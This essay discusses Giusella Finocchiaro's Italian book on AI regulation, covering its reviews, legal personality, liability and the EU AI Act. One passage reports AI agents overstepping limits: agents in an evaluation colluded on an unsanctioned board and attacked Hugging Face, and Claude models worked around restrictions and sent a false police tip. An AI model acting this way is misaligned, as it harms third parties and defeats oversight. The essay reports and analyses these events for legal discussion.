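# Giusella Finocchiaro's "Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?" and its arguments on regulating AI

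## The book, its author and its reception in Italy

*Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* ("Artificial intelligence: which rules?") is a short Italian book about how the law should deal with artificial intelligence. Its author, Giusella Finocchiaro, is professor of private law and internet law at the University of Bologna. Il Mulino published it in early 2024, while the European Union was finishing the AI Act, a law that sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Finocchiaro asks why people demand rules for AI, what those rules should cover and what kind of norm would be suitable. She also criticizes the EU's approach on several points.

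Scaringella (2024) listed the book at 128 pages and 12 euros in February 2024, in *Inchiostri*, a column of short book notices in the monthly *Formiche*. The book therefore came out at about the time when EU negotiators had reached a deal on the AI Act, in December 2023, but the European Parliament had not yet voted on the text. Finocchiaro was writing about a nearly finished law, and parts of her case go back to a much earlier draft.

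Finocchiaro wrote for general readers as well as lawyers, a point Scalera (2024) stresses in *I.A.: il “complesso di Frankenstein” e l’urgenza di regolare*, a review for the online law journal *Giustizia Insieme*. The book's public presentation in Reggio Emilia on 22 April 2024 is consistent with this. The programme, Unimore's *Presentazione del libro Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* (2024), shows that the education department of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia hosted it. The discussants were Rita Cucchiara, who teaches computer vision, and Andrea Mora, who teaches private law. Students training to work in nurseries could count the seminar series towards their degree, and schoolteachers received a certificate for two hours of professional training.

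Scalera and Della Morte (2024) together give the best outline of the book's contents. Gabriele Della Morte's review, *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?*, shares the book's title and describes it as a pamphlet of a few brief chapters. Scalera finds three main themes: the fear that AI arouses, the seductive vocabulary people use for it, and the rhetoric about it that seeps into legal reasoning. Finocchiaro then discusses definitions of AI, whether an AI system could be a legal person, and who should pay when one causes damage. She goes on to ask what lawmakers should regulate and how, and ends with her criticisms of the AI Act. Her examples include who answers for a self-driving car and who counts as the author of a picture made by an AI system. She also quotes the philosopher Emanuele Severino on the destiny of technology and recalls *Apocalittici e integrati*, Umberto Eco's essays on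 the people who dread mass culture and the people who embrace it.

Scalera and Della Morte are therefore the main witnesses to what is in the book. They put a few of Finocchiaro's sentences in quotation marks and paraphrase the rest, so a claim such as "the book treats the AI Act as too rigid" rests on Scalera's word. Her essays of 2022 and 2023 are different evidence. Every word in them is hers, but she wrote them about the European Commission's draft, and she could have changed her mind before the book. (There is little sign that she did.)

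### Finocchiaro's earlier work

Finocchiaro had been publishing on law and digital technology for more than two decades before ChatGPT appeared, so the book is not just a quick response to it. The footnotes of Finocchiaro (2022), in *La proposta di Regolamento sull'intelligenza artificiale*, list her 1997 volume on computer contracts, a 2001 article on the law of online contracts, a 2002 article on contracts concluded by "software agents", in whose title she asks whether this is a false legal problem, and a 2020 article on AI and liability. She has also long been interested in misleading words, and first worked on metaphor as a legal tool in a 2000 commentary on digital signatures.

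Another influence is the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model laws that states can adopt as their own. Finocchiaro has written about its role in developing electronic commerce law. She takes the principle of technology neutrality from UNCITRAL's work, starting with its 1996 model law on electronic commerce. Under this principle, the law should state the aim and leave the technical means open. She treats this as the fundamental principle for any law on technology and worries that frightened legislators abandon it.

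UNCITRAL also supplied a precedent for her doubts about a single big AI statute. In May 2019 it held a workshop in Rome with UNIDROIT, the international institute for the unification of private law, on smart contracts, AI and distributed ledgers. In *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Finocchiaro (2022) reports the workshop's conclusions that legislators should adapt existing legal instruments and add a few simple rules in a limited number of sectors to help the technology develop. The workshop favoured new law in only a few areas, including liability for damage.

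The two essays from 2022 are the closest to the book. In the one on the Commission's proposal, which began as a talk in Venice in November 2021, she sets out the dangers of fear and rhetoric. The other, in a public law quarterly, covers the definition of AI, the geopolitics behind the European proposal and her criticisms of it. *The regulation of artificial intelligence* (Finocchiaro, 2023), published in the journal *AI & Society*, is an English counterpart of that second essay.

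The book follows Finocchiaro's earlier essays very closely, if Scalera's summary is accurate. In the quarterly, Finocchiaro wrote that the system in the proposal "appears rigid", because developers will build new systems and find new ways to implement old ones, and the level of risk will change. Scalera gives the book's criticism with the same adjective and the same two reasons, almost word for word. His summary also matches the Venice essay in saying that legal personality for AI increases legal complexity instead of reducing it. Scalera uses no quotation marks in these places, so he may have drawn on the essays directly, but the simpler explanation is that Finocchiaro reused her own text in the book.

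### The AI Act and the data protection law before it

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, in a draft of 85 articles. Briganti Dini, in *The EU's Response to the Fragmented Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the complicated process that followed, with a public consultation, thousands of amendments, heavy corporate lobbying and scrutiny from civil society. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The law, now Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is horizontal, meaning that it covers the technology in all its uses. Sectoral regulation would instead set separate rules for medicine, finance and so on.

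The definition of AI changed between the 2021 draft and the adopted text. The draft defined an AI system as software that used one of the techniques listed in an annex (machine learning, logic-based methods, statistics) to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by humans. The adopted text drops the list and defines an AI system as an automated system with some autonomy that infers from its inputs how to generate such outputs. Both definitions are broad. Finocchiaro complained about the breadth of the first, and Scalera calls the second extremely general.

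In her essay in the quarterly, Finocchiaro attributes the EU's choice of a single law for all AI to geopolitics. The Commission spoke of preserving the EU's technological leadership, but she replies that the EU has no such leadership in AI. She quotes a 2021 estimate that the United States and China attract 80 per cent of the world's yearly investment in AI and blockchain, and Europe 7 per cent. She thinks the EU competes in making rules instead and hopes that other regions will copy them, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". The draft law supports her view, since it covered providers outside the EU whenever someone used their system's output inside it.

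The Act sorts AI systems into four classes of risk. The examples here are ones that Della Morte gives in his review:

| Risk class | What follows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | A ban | Social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour |
| High | Strict limits and conditions | Robot-assisted surgery |
| Limited | Duties of transparency | Chatbots, which must not pretend to be human |
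| Minimal or none | No restrictions | Spam filters |

In 2022 Finocchiaro counted three classes, because the Commission's own explanation of the draft put low and minimal risk together.

Most of the 2021 draft was about high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider had to put it through a conformity assessment that ended with the CE mark. The provider also had to:

- run a risk management process for the whole life of the system
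- meet quality criteria for the training data
- write technical documentation
- make the system log its own operation
- design it so that people can supervise it

The annex of high-risk uses in that draft included recruitment, credit scoring and admission to schools or training courses. Della Morte points out that the Commission can amend the annex of the adopted law, and he thinks people will need to watch how each activity is classified.

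Finocchiaro repeatedly compares the AI Act with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law of 2016. Both work by managing risk, but the GDPR does so under a principle known by its English name, *accountability*. The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, must choose safeguards that suit its own processing and be able to prove that it adopted them. A hospital with genetic records and a bakery with a mailing list have the same duty but should end up with very different safeguards, and no legislator has to write out either set in advance. When the processing changes, the controller must reconsider its safeguards. Scalera adds in a note that the controller takes responsibility for the assessment as well as for carrying it out, so a hospital that underrates its own risks cannot use their absence from the law as an excuse. Under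 the AI Act, the legislator decides which systems are high-risk, and much of Finocchiaro's criticism starts from that difference.

### Reviews and reprints

The best-known reviewer was Sabino Cassese, a scholar of administrative law and former judge of Italy's Constitutional Court, who reviewed the book in the financial daily *Il Sole 24 Ore* on 7 April 2024. IRPA, an Italian research institute on public administration, announced the review in a single line about the questions "and some possible answers" on the norms and limits of AI. That line doesn't show whether Cassese's review was favourable or critical.

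Scalera's review followed on 18 May. He stresses the "urgency to regulate", which Finocchiaro traces to the fear that technology will overpower us, and he takes his title from the "Frankenstein complex". He calls the book lucid and Finocchiaro one of Italy's leading experts in the field. Most of the review is summary. He raises no objections, and what he adds supports the book. Finocchiaro warns that European rules must not isolate Europe, and Scalera observes that the United States and China seem to be moving towards similar principles. He cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and China's measures on generative AI of the same year.

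The jurist Della Morte reviewed the book in the journal *Il Mulino* on 13 July 2024. He recommends it as an introduction to the subject and says he can share its perspective. He finds Finocchiaro's separation of what to regulate from how to regulate it the most interesting part. He also insists that lawyers who feel lost when faced with neural networks must not retreat from the need for rules, and that the answer has to be supranational. He later introduced a volume on AI and law from a conference at the Catholic University of Milan. In that *Introduzione*, Della Morte (2026) maintains that AI governance needs a dialogue between technical and legal experts, which is consistent with his approval of a book that starts by asking what the technology is.

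This review is warm, but I would discount that a little because *Il Mulino* is the journal of the book's publisher.

Neither he nor Scalera includes a reply to Finocchiaro from a defender of the AI Act, so their agreement is weak evidence that her criticisms are right.

In August 2024 Alessandro Marzocchi, who describes himself as a rusty jurist, posted Della Morte's review to a mailing list at the Polytechnic of Turin. Della Morte had written that neural networks overturn the classic model of causality, in which one can trace a choice back to its reasons and assign responsibility. Marzocchi doubted this, arguing that the law has always used causality as a tool. He also suggested returning to the old name "electronic brain", and another subscriber preferred "mechanical intelligence". Marzocchi's objection about causality was to the review, not to Finocchiaro, but the exchange over names shows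 that her complaint about the word "intelligence" found an audience outside the law reviews.

The book kept selling, and in April 2025 the blog of Finocchiaro's law firm announced the third reprint (Studio Legale Finocchiaro, 2025). Reprints vary in size, so it is hard to say how many copies that means.

Studio Legale Finocchiaro (2024) announced Finocchiaro's next book, *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The law of artificial intelligence"), in October 2024. In *AI e regolamentazione risk-based*, written after the AI Act came into force, Finocchiaro (2025) again asked whether the Act's approach gives European rights and values any better protection, a question she had raised about the draft in 2022.

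## Fear, misleading words and who pays for harm done by AI

Before she criticizes any particular law, Finocchiaro attributes the urgent demand for laws on AI to fear. In Scalera's account of the book, people call for new rules to calm themselves. The "Frankenstein complex" in the title of his review refers to Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about a creature that escapes its maker. Della Morte finds the same story in the Golem, the clay giant of Jewish legend, and connects it with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

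### From fear to minute rules

Finocchiaro had already set out the full argument in her Venice essay of 2022. It has four steps:

1. People fear that AI systems will take decisions on their own, turn against human beings or behave in ways that nobody planned. Science fiction feeds the fear, but it starts from a real property of machine learning, whose results are hard to predict.
2. Fear turns into an anxious need for control.
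3. An anxious legislator tries to control everything, and so writes extremely detailed rules that amount to a photograph of today's technology.
4. Such rules can't evolve, and they regulate in detail something that nobody fully understands yet. AI needs a clear frame and firm principles instead.

She calls the fears that films and novels feed "unfounded". This fits badly with her first step, because if the results of machine learning are hard to predict, people who worry about unplanned behaviour have a point. Even when a fear comes from a novel, its origin doesn't settle whether a rule is needed. Someone terrified of flying may be wrong about the odds of a crash, but inspecting aircraft is still a good idea.

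In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation by OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic then reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October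 2026).

The incidents show that unplanned behaviour doesn't only happen in films, but they don't support the more lurid fear that machines will turn on humanity. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored, and Anthropic called the impact of its cases minimal. If anything, the incidents support the second half of Finocchiaro's argument, about what frightened legislators do. The 2021 draft of the AI Act listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and it is hard to see where hundreds of test agents attacking another company would fit in that list.

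The link between fear and detailed rules is weaker, and one of Finocchiaro's own examples counts against it. In a 2020 essay on AI and liability, which Italy's school for judges reprinted in *Rapporti patrimoniali e nuove tecnologie* (Scuola superiore della magistratura, 2024), she criticizes a provision on blockchain that the Italian parliament added to a decree in February 2019. The provision defined "smart contracts" and treated them as written contracts only if the parties identified themselves by a process that a government agency still had to specify. Finocchiaro objects that this ties the law to one technology and slows that technology down. But the decree was meant to support and simplify business. Parliament seems to have been eager about blockchain, not afraid of it, and still wrote a bad detailed rule.

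The 2020 essay has better evidence for a more modest claim, that lawyers call for new laws too quickly. They have done so since the 1960s, over software, privacy, electronic documents and online commerce. By Finocchiaro's count, only data protection got an entirely new body of law. Italy amended its copyright statute to cover software and left the civil code's contract rules unchanged for online sales.

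Her example of fiction influencing law is a European Parliament resolution of February 2017 on robotics, which cited Asimov's laws, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. The resolution was fairly sober about them, though, and said they should apply to the people who design, make and use robots, because the laws can't be converted into machine code. Della Morte reads Asimov's laws as an early version of the idea that humans must stay in control of the device. That principle is reasonable even though it appeared in science fiction.

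### Intelligence, oracles and spells

Finocchiaro thinks that the vocabulary of AI makes the fear worse. Scalera lists four of the words she objects to:

- "intelligence", for what the software does
- "oracle", for a system that answers questions
- "hallucination", for a wrong output from ChatGPT
- "spell", for text that a user slips into a prompt to get round the restrictions on ChatGPT and similar systems

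The word she criticizes most is "intelligence". In the 2020 essay, she argues that it misleads lawyers into assuming that intelligence must come from an intelligent being. They then treat that being as a subject that could have rights and duties, although nobody has argued for this. She compares two ways of describing the same event. One can say that software using an AI application produced a certain result, or that an intelligent robot acted in a certain way, which already suggests someone to blame.

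To avoid this, she turns to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to compare what machines and people do instead of defining intelligence. If we call a process intelligent when a person carries it out, we can call it intelligent when a machine does. AI is then the science of making computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. Scalera attributes this definition to Turing, but it is a later paraphrase. In *Il contratto nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2018), Finocchiaro took it from a report by the Aspen Institute Italia, which introduced it with the words "paraphrasing Alan Turing".

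The definition does what Finocchiaro wants because it compares results without mentioning a being behind them. But it would make a poor legal definition. Long division requires intelligence when a child does it, so a pocket calculator would count as AI. She complains that the definition in the draft AI Act was too broad, and this one is at least as broad. It is more useful for helping lawyers think clearly before they start work.

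Finocchiaro suggests replacing "intelligence" with "machine learning", which she explains as automatic learning based on data. Della Morte agrees. The term is more exact, but it is still a metaphor, because "learning" also describes what people and animals do. "Machine learning" also leaves out systems that follow handwritten rules, which the 2021 draft counted as AI.

Her complaint is most useful in practice when applied to the word "hallucination". Della Morte gives the example of the American lawyer Schwartz, who filed a brief that ChatGPT had written. Its precedents had dates, parties' names and everything else a citation needs, but they were all invented. According to Della Morte, a system of this kind is designed to produce text that looks credible, so it is working normally when it invents a precedent. The word "hallucination" may lead lawyers to expect such errors to be rare and easy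 to spot, but those who know that the system produces plausible text will look up every case.

It is less clear that the words have misled legislators. The AI Act has "artificial intelligence" in its title, but it defines an AI system as an automated system, puts the duties on the companies and people who supply or use it, and doesn't make any system a legal subject. Human vocabulary can also explain much more than the legally safer "the software produced a certain result". METR explained the Hugging Face attack by a motive, learning how the evaluation was scored, which helps an engineer guess what similar agents might do next.

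### Should an AI system be a legal person?

The move from calling machines "intelligent" to treating them as legal subjects reached an official text. In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long term, so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

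The proposal answers a real difficulty. When ordinary software causes damage, Finocchiaro says, the existing rules point to its author or producer. Some machine learning systems are different because the author, the producer, the seller and the user all can't foresee the result. It may then be hard to show that any of them was careless. The 2020 essay gives her case against electronic persons, which goes like this:

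1. Whoever is liable for damage has to pay for it, and an AI system owns nothing to pay with.
2. The law could set aside money for the system. But it could set aside the same money for victims without making the system a person.
3. Liability for fault depends on intent or negligence, and it makes little sense to look for either in a program.
4. If liability doesn't depend on fault, someone will have to pay whether or not the program is a person.

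Giving AI legal personality therefore adds a complicated legal construction without settling who should bear the loss, which Finocchiaro considers the real problem. Scalera also reports this conclusion from the book.

Suppose that a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, who needs €300,000 for treatment and lost earnings. If the driving system is an electronic person, the court orders it to pay, but it has no money. So the law must have created a fund in advance, and somebody must have decided who pays into it. Perhaps the carmaker contributes 60 per cent, the software supplier 30 and the owner 10. That decision settles who bears the loss, and the pedestrian can claim from the fund directly, so the electronic person is unnecessary. Compulsory motor insurance already pays victims without treating the car as a person.

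Finocchiaro would base the new law on such a fund or on insurance. The parties to the business would share strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Compensation wouldn't depend on finding the error either. In the example, the pedestrian shouldn't have to wait for compensation while engineers try to find out why the system failed to recognize a person, since that might take months and they might never succeed.

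If the shares are fixed whatever went wrong, a careful carmaker pays as much per accident as a careless one, a problem Finocchiaro doesn't discuss. Insurers could correct this by charging careless carmakers more, but somebody would still have to look for errors to find out which carmakers were careless. She also recommends accountability, under which the party that benefits most must take precautions and show what it did. She doesn't say whether a company that proves it took good precautions would then pay less. If so, payment would again depend on fault.

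The best-known author on the other side is the German legal theorist Gunther Teubner, whose book on software agents as "digital legal subjects" Finocchiaro cites in a footnote. Teubner would give software agents a limited legal capacity to act for someone else, but not full personhood. The user would answer for the agent's wrong decisions roughly as an employer answers for an employee's. Finocchiaro's argument about missing assets doesn't work against this proposal, since the user pays. She could reply that a rule making users liable would achieve the same result more simply.

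Defenders of legal personality for AI also point to companies. A company has no mind or body either, and it owns only what people have put into it, so they argue that a lack of assets at the start can't be a decisive objection. Finocchiaro accepts that the law can work by metaphor and that the company is a successful case. But she thinks corporate personality succeeded in making the law simpler, because one name replaces many relations among shareholders, managers and creditors. An electronic person would add a name without changing the relations among carmaker, supplier and owner.

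A company's legal personality usually protects its shareholders, who can lose only what they invested. A carmaker could use an electronic person to protect itself in the same way, by giving it a small fund and leaving victims to bear any losses the fund couldn't cover. Finocchiaro doesn't make this argument, but it strengthens her conclusion.

Her case is limited to liability for damage, but legal personality could also matter for other things, such as whether an AI system can own the copyright in a picture. In *Riflessioni su intelligenza artificiale e soggettività giuridica*, Tasso examines arguments for and against it from copyright, company law and liability, and finds the question open enough to outline a possible law. Finocchiaro does have an answer for contracts. She notes that UNCITRAL held in the 1990s that the ordinary rules for attributing acts to people could cover "electronic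 agents", even autonomous ones.

Della Morte worries that neural networks stop lawyers from tracing responsibility. In *cervello elettronico, si diceva una volta*, Marzocchi replies with an argument based on an old maxim in which the judge asks for the facts and supplies the law.

Both have a point, because tracing an injury to the car is different from tracing why the car didn't stop. Nobody doubts that the car injured the pedestrian, but the reason it didn't stop is hard to find in a neural network. A court needs that reason mainly to decide whether someone was at fault, so strict liability avoids the problem in this case. It helps less when the causal link itself is uncertain, for example when a doctor follows a system's mistaken advice and the patient might have died anyway.

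### The liability law she called for

Finocchiaro is sceptical of most new AI legislation, but liability is one of the few areas where she asked for it. The AI Act doesn't fill the gap. As Scalera notes, its requirements for providers of high-risk systems don't help settle who compensates a victim.

The EU tried to settle that separately. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, which was close to what Finocchiaro proposed in the same year. The Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 was more cautious. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have made two changes to help victims:

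- Courts would presume that there was a causal link, and the defendant could try to disprove it.
- Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage.

Victims would still have had to argue about fault, only with better tools, so this was not the system that Finocchiaro wanted.

On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. In May Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The formal withdrawal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The withdrawal fits poorly with the theory that fear drives European lawmaking on AI, because EU politicians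 dropped a law that would have helped people harmed by AI systems.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, did survive. It replaces 1985 rules under which producers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. According to the European Parliament's summary, "product" now includes software, and online platforms can be liable for defective products sold through them. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date from 9 December in May. Italy's cabinet gave preliminary approval to its implementing decree on 4 August, according to the Governo italiano's *Atto del Governo n. 434* (2026).

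This is a real improvement for the injured pedestrian, who can now base a claim against the producer on the driving software itself. It is also the kind of reform Finocchiaro generally prefers, in which legislators adapt an old law. Cevolani (2025), in *La nuova disciplina europea della responsabilità per danno da prodotti difettosi*, finds that the directive largely follows the previous regime but updates the provisions on digital products and makes proof easier. The victim's claim still depends on a defect, however, so the search for the error remains.

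The directive also compensates only people, so a company such as Hugging Face couldn't use it, and it doesn't cover lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A business that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for a ruinous purchase the agent makes.

The idea of a separate liability law has returned, partly because of incidents with AI agents, some of which happened during testing, before any product was on sale. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European attempt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that MEPs are divided. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in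 your house, we never call it innovative".

In the meantime, victims and governments have to use general law. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The state could sue without anyone first making the agents legal persons, as Finocchiaro would expect. But it alleges that the attack was foreseeable and the safeguards inadequate, so the case may well depend on the kind of inquiry into fault that she wanted to make unnecessary.

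## What to regulate, and whether by rules or principles

After fear and vocabulary, the book turns to the choices that legislators have to make. Della Morte's review, which Marzocchi copied into *cervello elettronico, si diceva una volta*, gives them in order:

1. Should the law cover AI as a whole, or particular applications, such as AI in medicine or finance?
2. Should it work through existing norms, new norms or principles?
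3. Who should set them: states, international bodies or the companies themselves?

Della Morte reports a definite answer only to the second question. For the other two, Finocchiaro's essays are the better guide to her reasoning.

### AI as a whole or one use at a time

Scalera puts the AI Act's horizontal approach, which makes the same provisions apply in a hospital and in a bank, first among the book's criticisms of the Act. In her 2022 essay in the public law quarterly, Finocchiaro argued that legislators who start from a specific problem can write a rule that solves it. The Commission did not start from one, and wrote provisions for problems that any AI application might cause in theory.

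She thinks this choice rests on an older one. Legislators can write new rules because a phenomenon is new, or they can only remove the legal obstacles to using a technology. Electronic commerce is an example of the second approach. Many legal systems required certain contracts to be in writing, which left people unsure whether an email would do. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law let an electronic message count as writing if people could still consult it later, so legislators didn't need to write a new law of contract.

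Similarly, when UNCITRAL and UNIDROIT asked at the 2019 workshop in Rome whether AI needed new international law, the answer was mostly no. Finocchiaro suggests extending this reasoning from contracts to data protection, health care, public administration, the courts, criminal law and copyright.

That is a big step, because both organisations work mainly on private and commercial law, where the parties usually want the deal and the law mostly needs to stay out of the way. Someone the police identify by facial recognition hasn't agreed to any deal. Removing obstacles makes sense if people should be using the technology, but the AI Act also had to settle whether they should. A sectoral law could ban police use of facial recognition, but it would then be new law for a new phenomenon. So someone can prefer sectoral law without favouring light regulation.

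The AI Act isn't purely horizontal either. Della Morte quotes the book's remark that it "ends up regulating specific applications", because so much depends on an activity's place in the four risk classes. The annex of high-risk uses resembles a list of sectors, from schools to border control and the courts. This weakens the objection to horizontal regulation, but the objection still holds insofar as a system for examining asylum applications and one for ranking warehouse workers have to meet the same requirements.

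In September 2023, while the EU was negotiating the final text, Finocchiaro gave a more balanced answer in a newspaper article with the legal scholar Oreste Pollicino. Finocchiaro and Pollicino, in *Intelligenza artificiale, una sfida trans-oceanica e la corsa contro il tempo*, ask whether AI needs a "law of horses" or a "law of animals". The image recalls a 1996 lecture by the American judge Frank Easterbrook. He argued that a course on the law of the horse would collect cases about horse sales and horse kicks and miss the general principles behind them, and he thought the same of internet law. Finocchiaro and Pollicino think that the law of animals works up to a point, and that a few questions need a law of horses:

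| Question | Their answer | Their reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts that an AI system concludes | Existing law, with some adapting | A contract is a contract, whoever or whatever concludes it |
| Authorship of AI-made art | Perhaps a new concept of author | Today's copyright law reflects the Romantic period |
| Damage from unpredictable systems | A new model of liability | The cause may lie in the program, the data or the user's prompt |
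| Use of personal data | A new model | Individual consent is unrealistic for large flows of data |

On contracts, Finocchiaro and Pollicino cite the Singapore case *Quoine*, in which the court applied ordinary contract law to cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. But those programs were deterministic, meaning they did exactly what their programmers had written, so the case is weak evidence about systems whose offers nobody can predict. Finocchiaro and Pollicino themselves treat predictability as decisive when they discuss liability.

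They call the exceptions few, but authorship, liability and personal data make up a large part of the debate about AI law, so the "law of horses" would be substantial.

Finocchiaro points out that the market for AI is global, while laws apply only within national borders. She thinks that in many cases only international rules will suffice. Her examples are projects on digital assets, automated contracting and algorithmic contracts, where countries have similar interests. An international agreement on police use of facial recognition is much harder to imagine.

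Della Morte adds an example of rules made by a company. Meta's Oversight Board, a committee of experts, reviews what Meta shows or removes on platforms with more than three billion active users. It applies shared principles that draw partly on international law. No state's law reaches so many people directly, but a company that sets up such a board can also weaken it. Della Morte thinks states and international organisations have to coordinate.

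### A hiring system under a rule and under a principle

Della Morte reports a definite answer, that regulating AI in general requires moving "from rules to principles". A rule specifies in detail what someone must do in a defined case. Principles are broader and more flexible, and his examples include transparency, non-discrimination and human oversight.

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply to a company, and an AI system picks the candidates for interview. A detailed rule might require any system that filters applications to select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. If the system picks 60 men and 28 women, the rates are 10 per cent and 7 per cent. Since 7 is 70 per cent of 10, the company has broken the rule. The company would have complied if the system had picked 32 women, and it could have checked this before inviting anyone.

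Now the company replaces the filter with an AI system that interviews every applicant and proposes a salary. The rule no longer applies because the new system doesn't filter applications, even if it offers women less money. The rule also never protected disabled applicants.

A principle would require employers not to discriminate in recruitment, whatever tools they use, and to be able to explain their choices. It would cover the filter, the interviewer and whatever comes next. But the company couldn't tell from it whether 28 women is too few. A court would have to look at the job, the applicants' qualifications and the company's reasons, perhaps years after the rejected women have found other work. Small companies may suffer most from this uncertainty, since they can't easily pay lawyers to predict a court's decision.

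The other objection is that principles delegate the power to decide what the law on a technology contains. Almada (2024), in *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence*, describes technology-neutral law as a way of delegating the same power. Parliament may vote for "non-discrimination", but a court or a standards body decides what the word means for the 28 women, so it matters who decides and what limits the law puts on them.

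The AI Act already works partly like this. As Finocchiaro notes, the 2021 draft required the training data of high-risk systems to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. For a hiring system, it isn't obvious whether the data should represent the people who usually apply, the current staff or the whole population. The EU leaves much of this detail to technical standards, which European standards organisations write with heavy involvement from industry.

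Finocchiaro wrote that the proposal gives considerable power to make norms to the bodies that work out the technical rules for certification, and that Europe can't protect fundamental rights merely by requiring a certificate based on those rules. Her complaint is fair, but it also counts against regulating by principles, because a legislator who states only principles leaves even more for others to decide.

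### Can principles be too general?

In the same essay, Finocchiaro objects that the proposal bans a few systems and otherwise refers to general principles, such as dignity, transparency and data protection, without saying how to apply them to AI. This objection is hard to reconcile with the book. If Della Morte quotes the book fairly, Finocchiaro now recommends principles for the general regulation of AI, and principles by definition leave their application open.

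The best way to reconcile the two is to look at the new tools she thought were missing in 2022. People could use them, alone or in organised groups, to get faster and more effective protection, particularly against discrimination. On this reading, the legislator can keep the principle broad as long as victims have a good way to enforce it. In the hiring example, the law could entitle the rejected women to the selection figures and let them bring a joint claim before a fast tribunal, where the company would have to justify the gap between 7 and 10 per cent. The same procedure would work against the AI interviewer, even if no legislator had foreseen it.

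Another proposal Finocchiaro supported in 2023 fits this reading. She and Pollicino were among more than 120 European professors who asked the EU to require public institutions and private powers to assess how their AI systems affect fundamental rights. This would be a new general duty, and costly for some users. But like accountability in data protection, it requires users to work out the risks in their own case. The adopted Act requires such an assessment from some users of high-risk systems.

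Another possible answer is to use principles in the general law and rules in the law for specific sectors. Della Morte's wording is compatible with this, since the claim he reports is about regulating AI in general. For example, the general law would forbid discrimination, and employment law would add the 80 per cent figure. That would resolve much of Finocchiaro's complaint that nobody says how the principles apply.

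Regulating by sector wouldn't stop detailed rules from becoming outdated, though. The rule about filtering applications was sectoral, and it still didn't cover the AI interviewer. Sectoral rules are probably easier to fix, because legislators can amend one without reopening a law that covers the whole economy.

General-purpose AI is harder to regulate by sector because the same model can rank job applicants, summarize medical records and write software. An employment regulator can check what a company does with the model, but it is badly placed to check how the developer trained and tested it. If every sector's regulator tried, the developer would face many overlapping inspections. Regulation by sector therefore works for uses of AI but needs to be supplemented for the models themselves.

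### Technology neutrality

Finocchiaro's preference for principles is close to her belief in technology neutrality, under which the law leaves the technical means open. She illustrates this neutrality in a footnote to the Venice essay with the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification. She says its definition of an "advanced" electronic signature is neutral because it doesn't refer to any specific technology. It describes what the signature must achieve, such as identifying the signer and revealing later changes to the document. The definition of a "qualified" signature isn't neutral, in her view, because it depends on preset levels of security.

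Finocchiaro doesn't mention that the less neutral definition gives the parties more certainty, the same trade-off as in the hiring example. Under the same regulation, a qualified signature has the legal effect of a handwritten one throughout the EU, while a court may have to decide how much legal weight an advanced signature has.

Neither Scalera nor Della Morte mentions any discussion of technology neutrality in the book, so the evidence that Finocchiaro applies the principle to AI comes from the essays. The book may well discuss it too, since she reused so much of her earlier work.

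In the Venice essay, Finocchiaro warns that legislators abandon neutrality when they are frightened, and she criticizes the Commission for requiring every future AI system to fit into a fixed grid. But legal scholars writing in 2025 have called the AI Act largely neutral, a disagreement that is partly about what "neutral" means.

In a wide sense, a neutral law treats AI like any other technology. The AI Act can't meet that test. An employer who uses an AI system to turn down women comes under its high-risk regime, while one who does the same by hand doesn't. (Ordinary discrimination law covers both.)

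In a narrower sense, a law is neutral if it doesn't choose among technical means, and the Act does quite well by that standard. Its duties for a hiring system depend on the system's purpose, whichever kind of machine learning it uses. Even the 2021 draft required a level of accuracy and cybersecurity adequate to the system's purpose, without setting a figure. This is how Finocchiaro thinks a neutral law should work. The draft's list of AI techniques was a lapse, but the adopted text dropped it.

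Her stronger point is that the grid will go out of date. This can happen even to a technology-neutral law, because a list of uses that names no technology can still miss uses people invent later.

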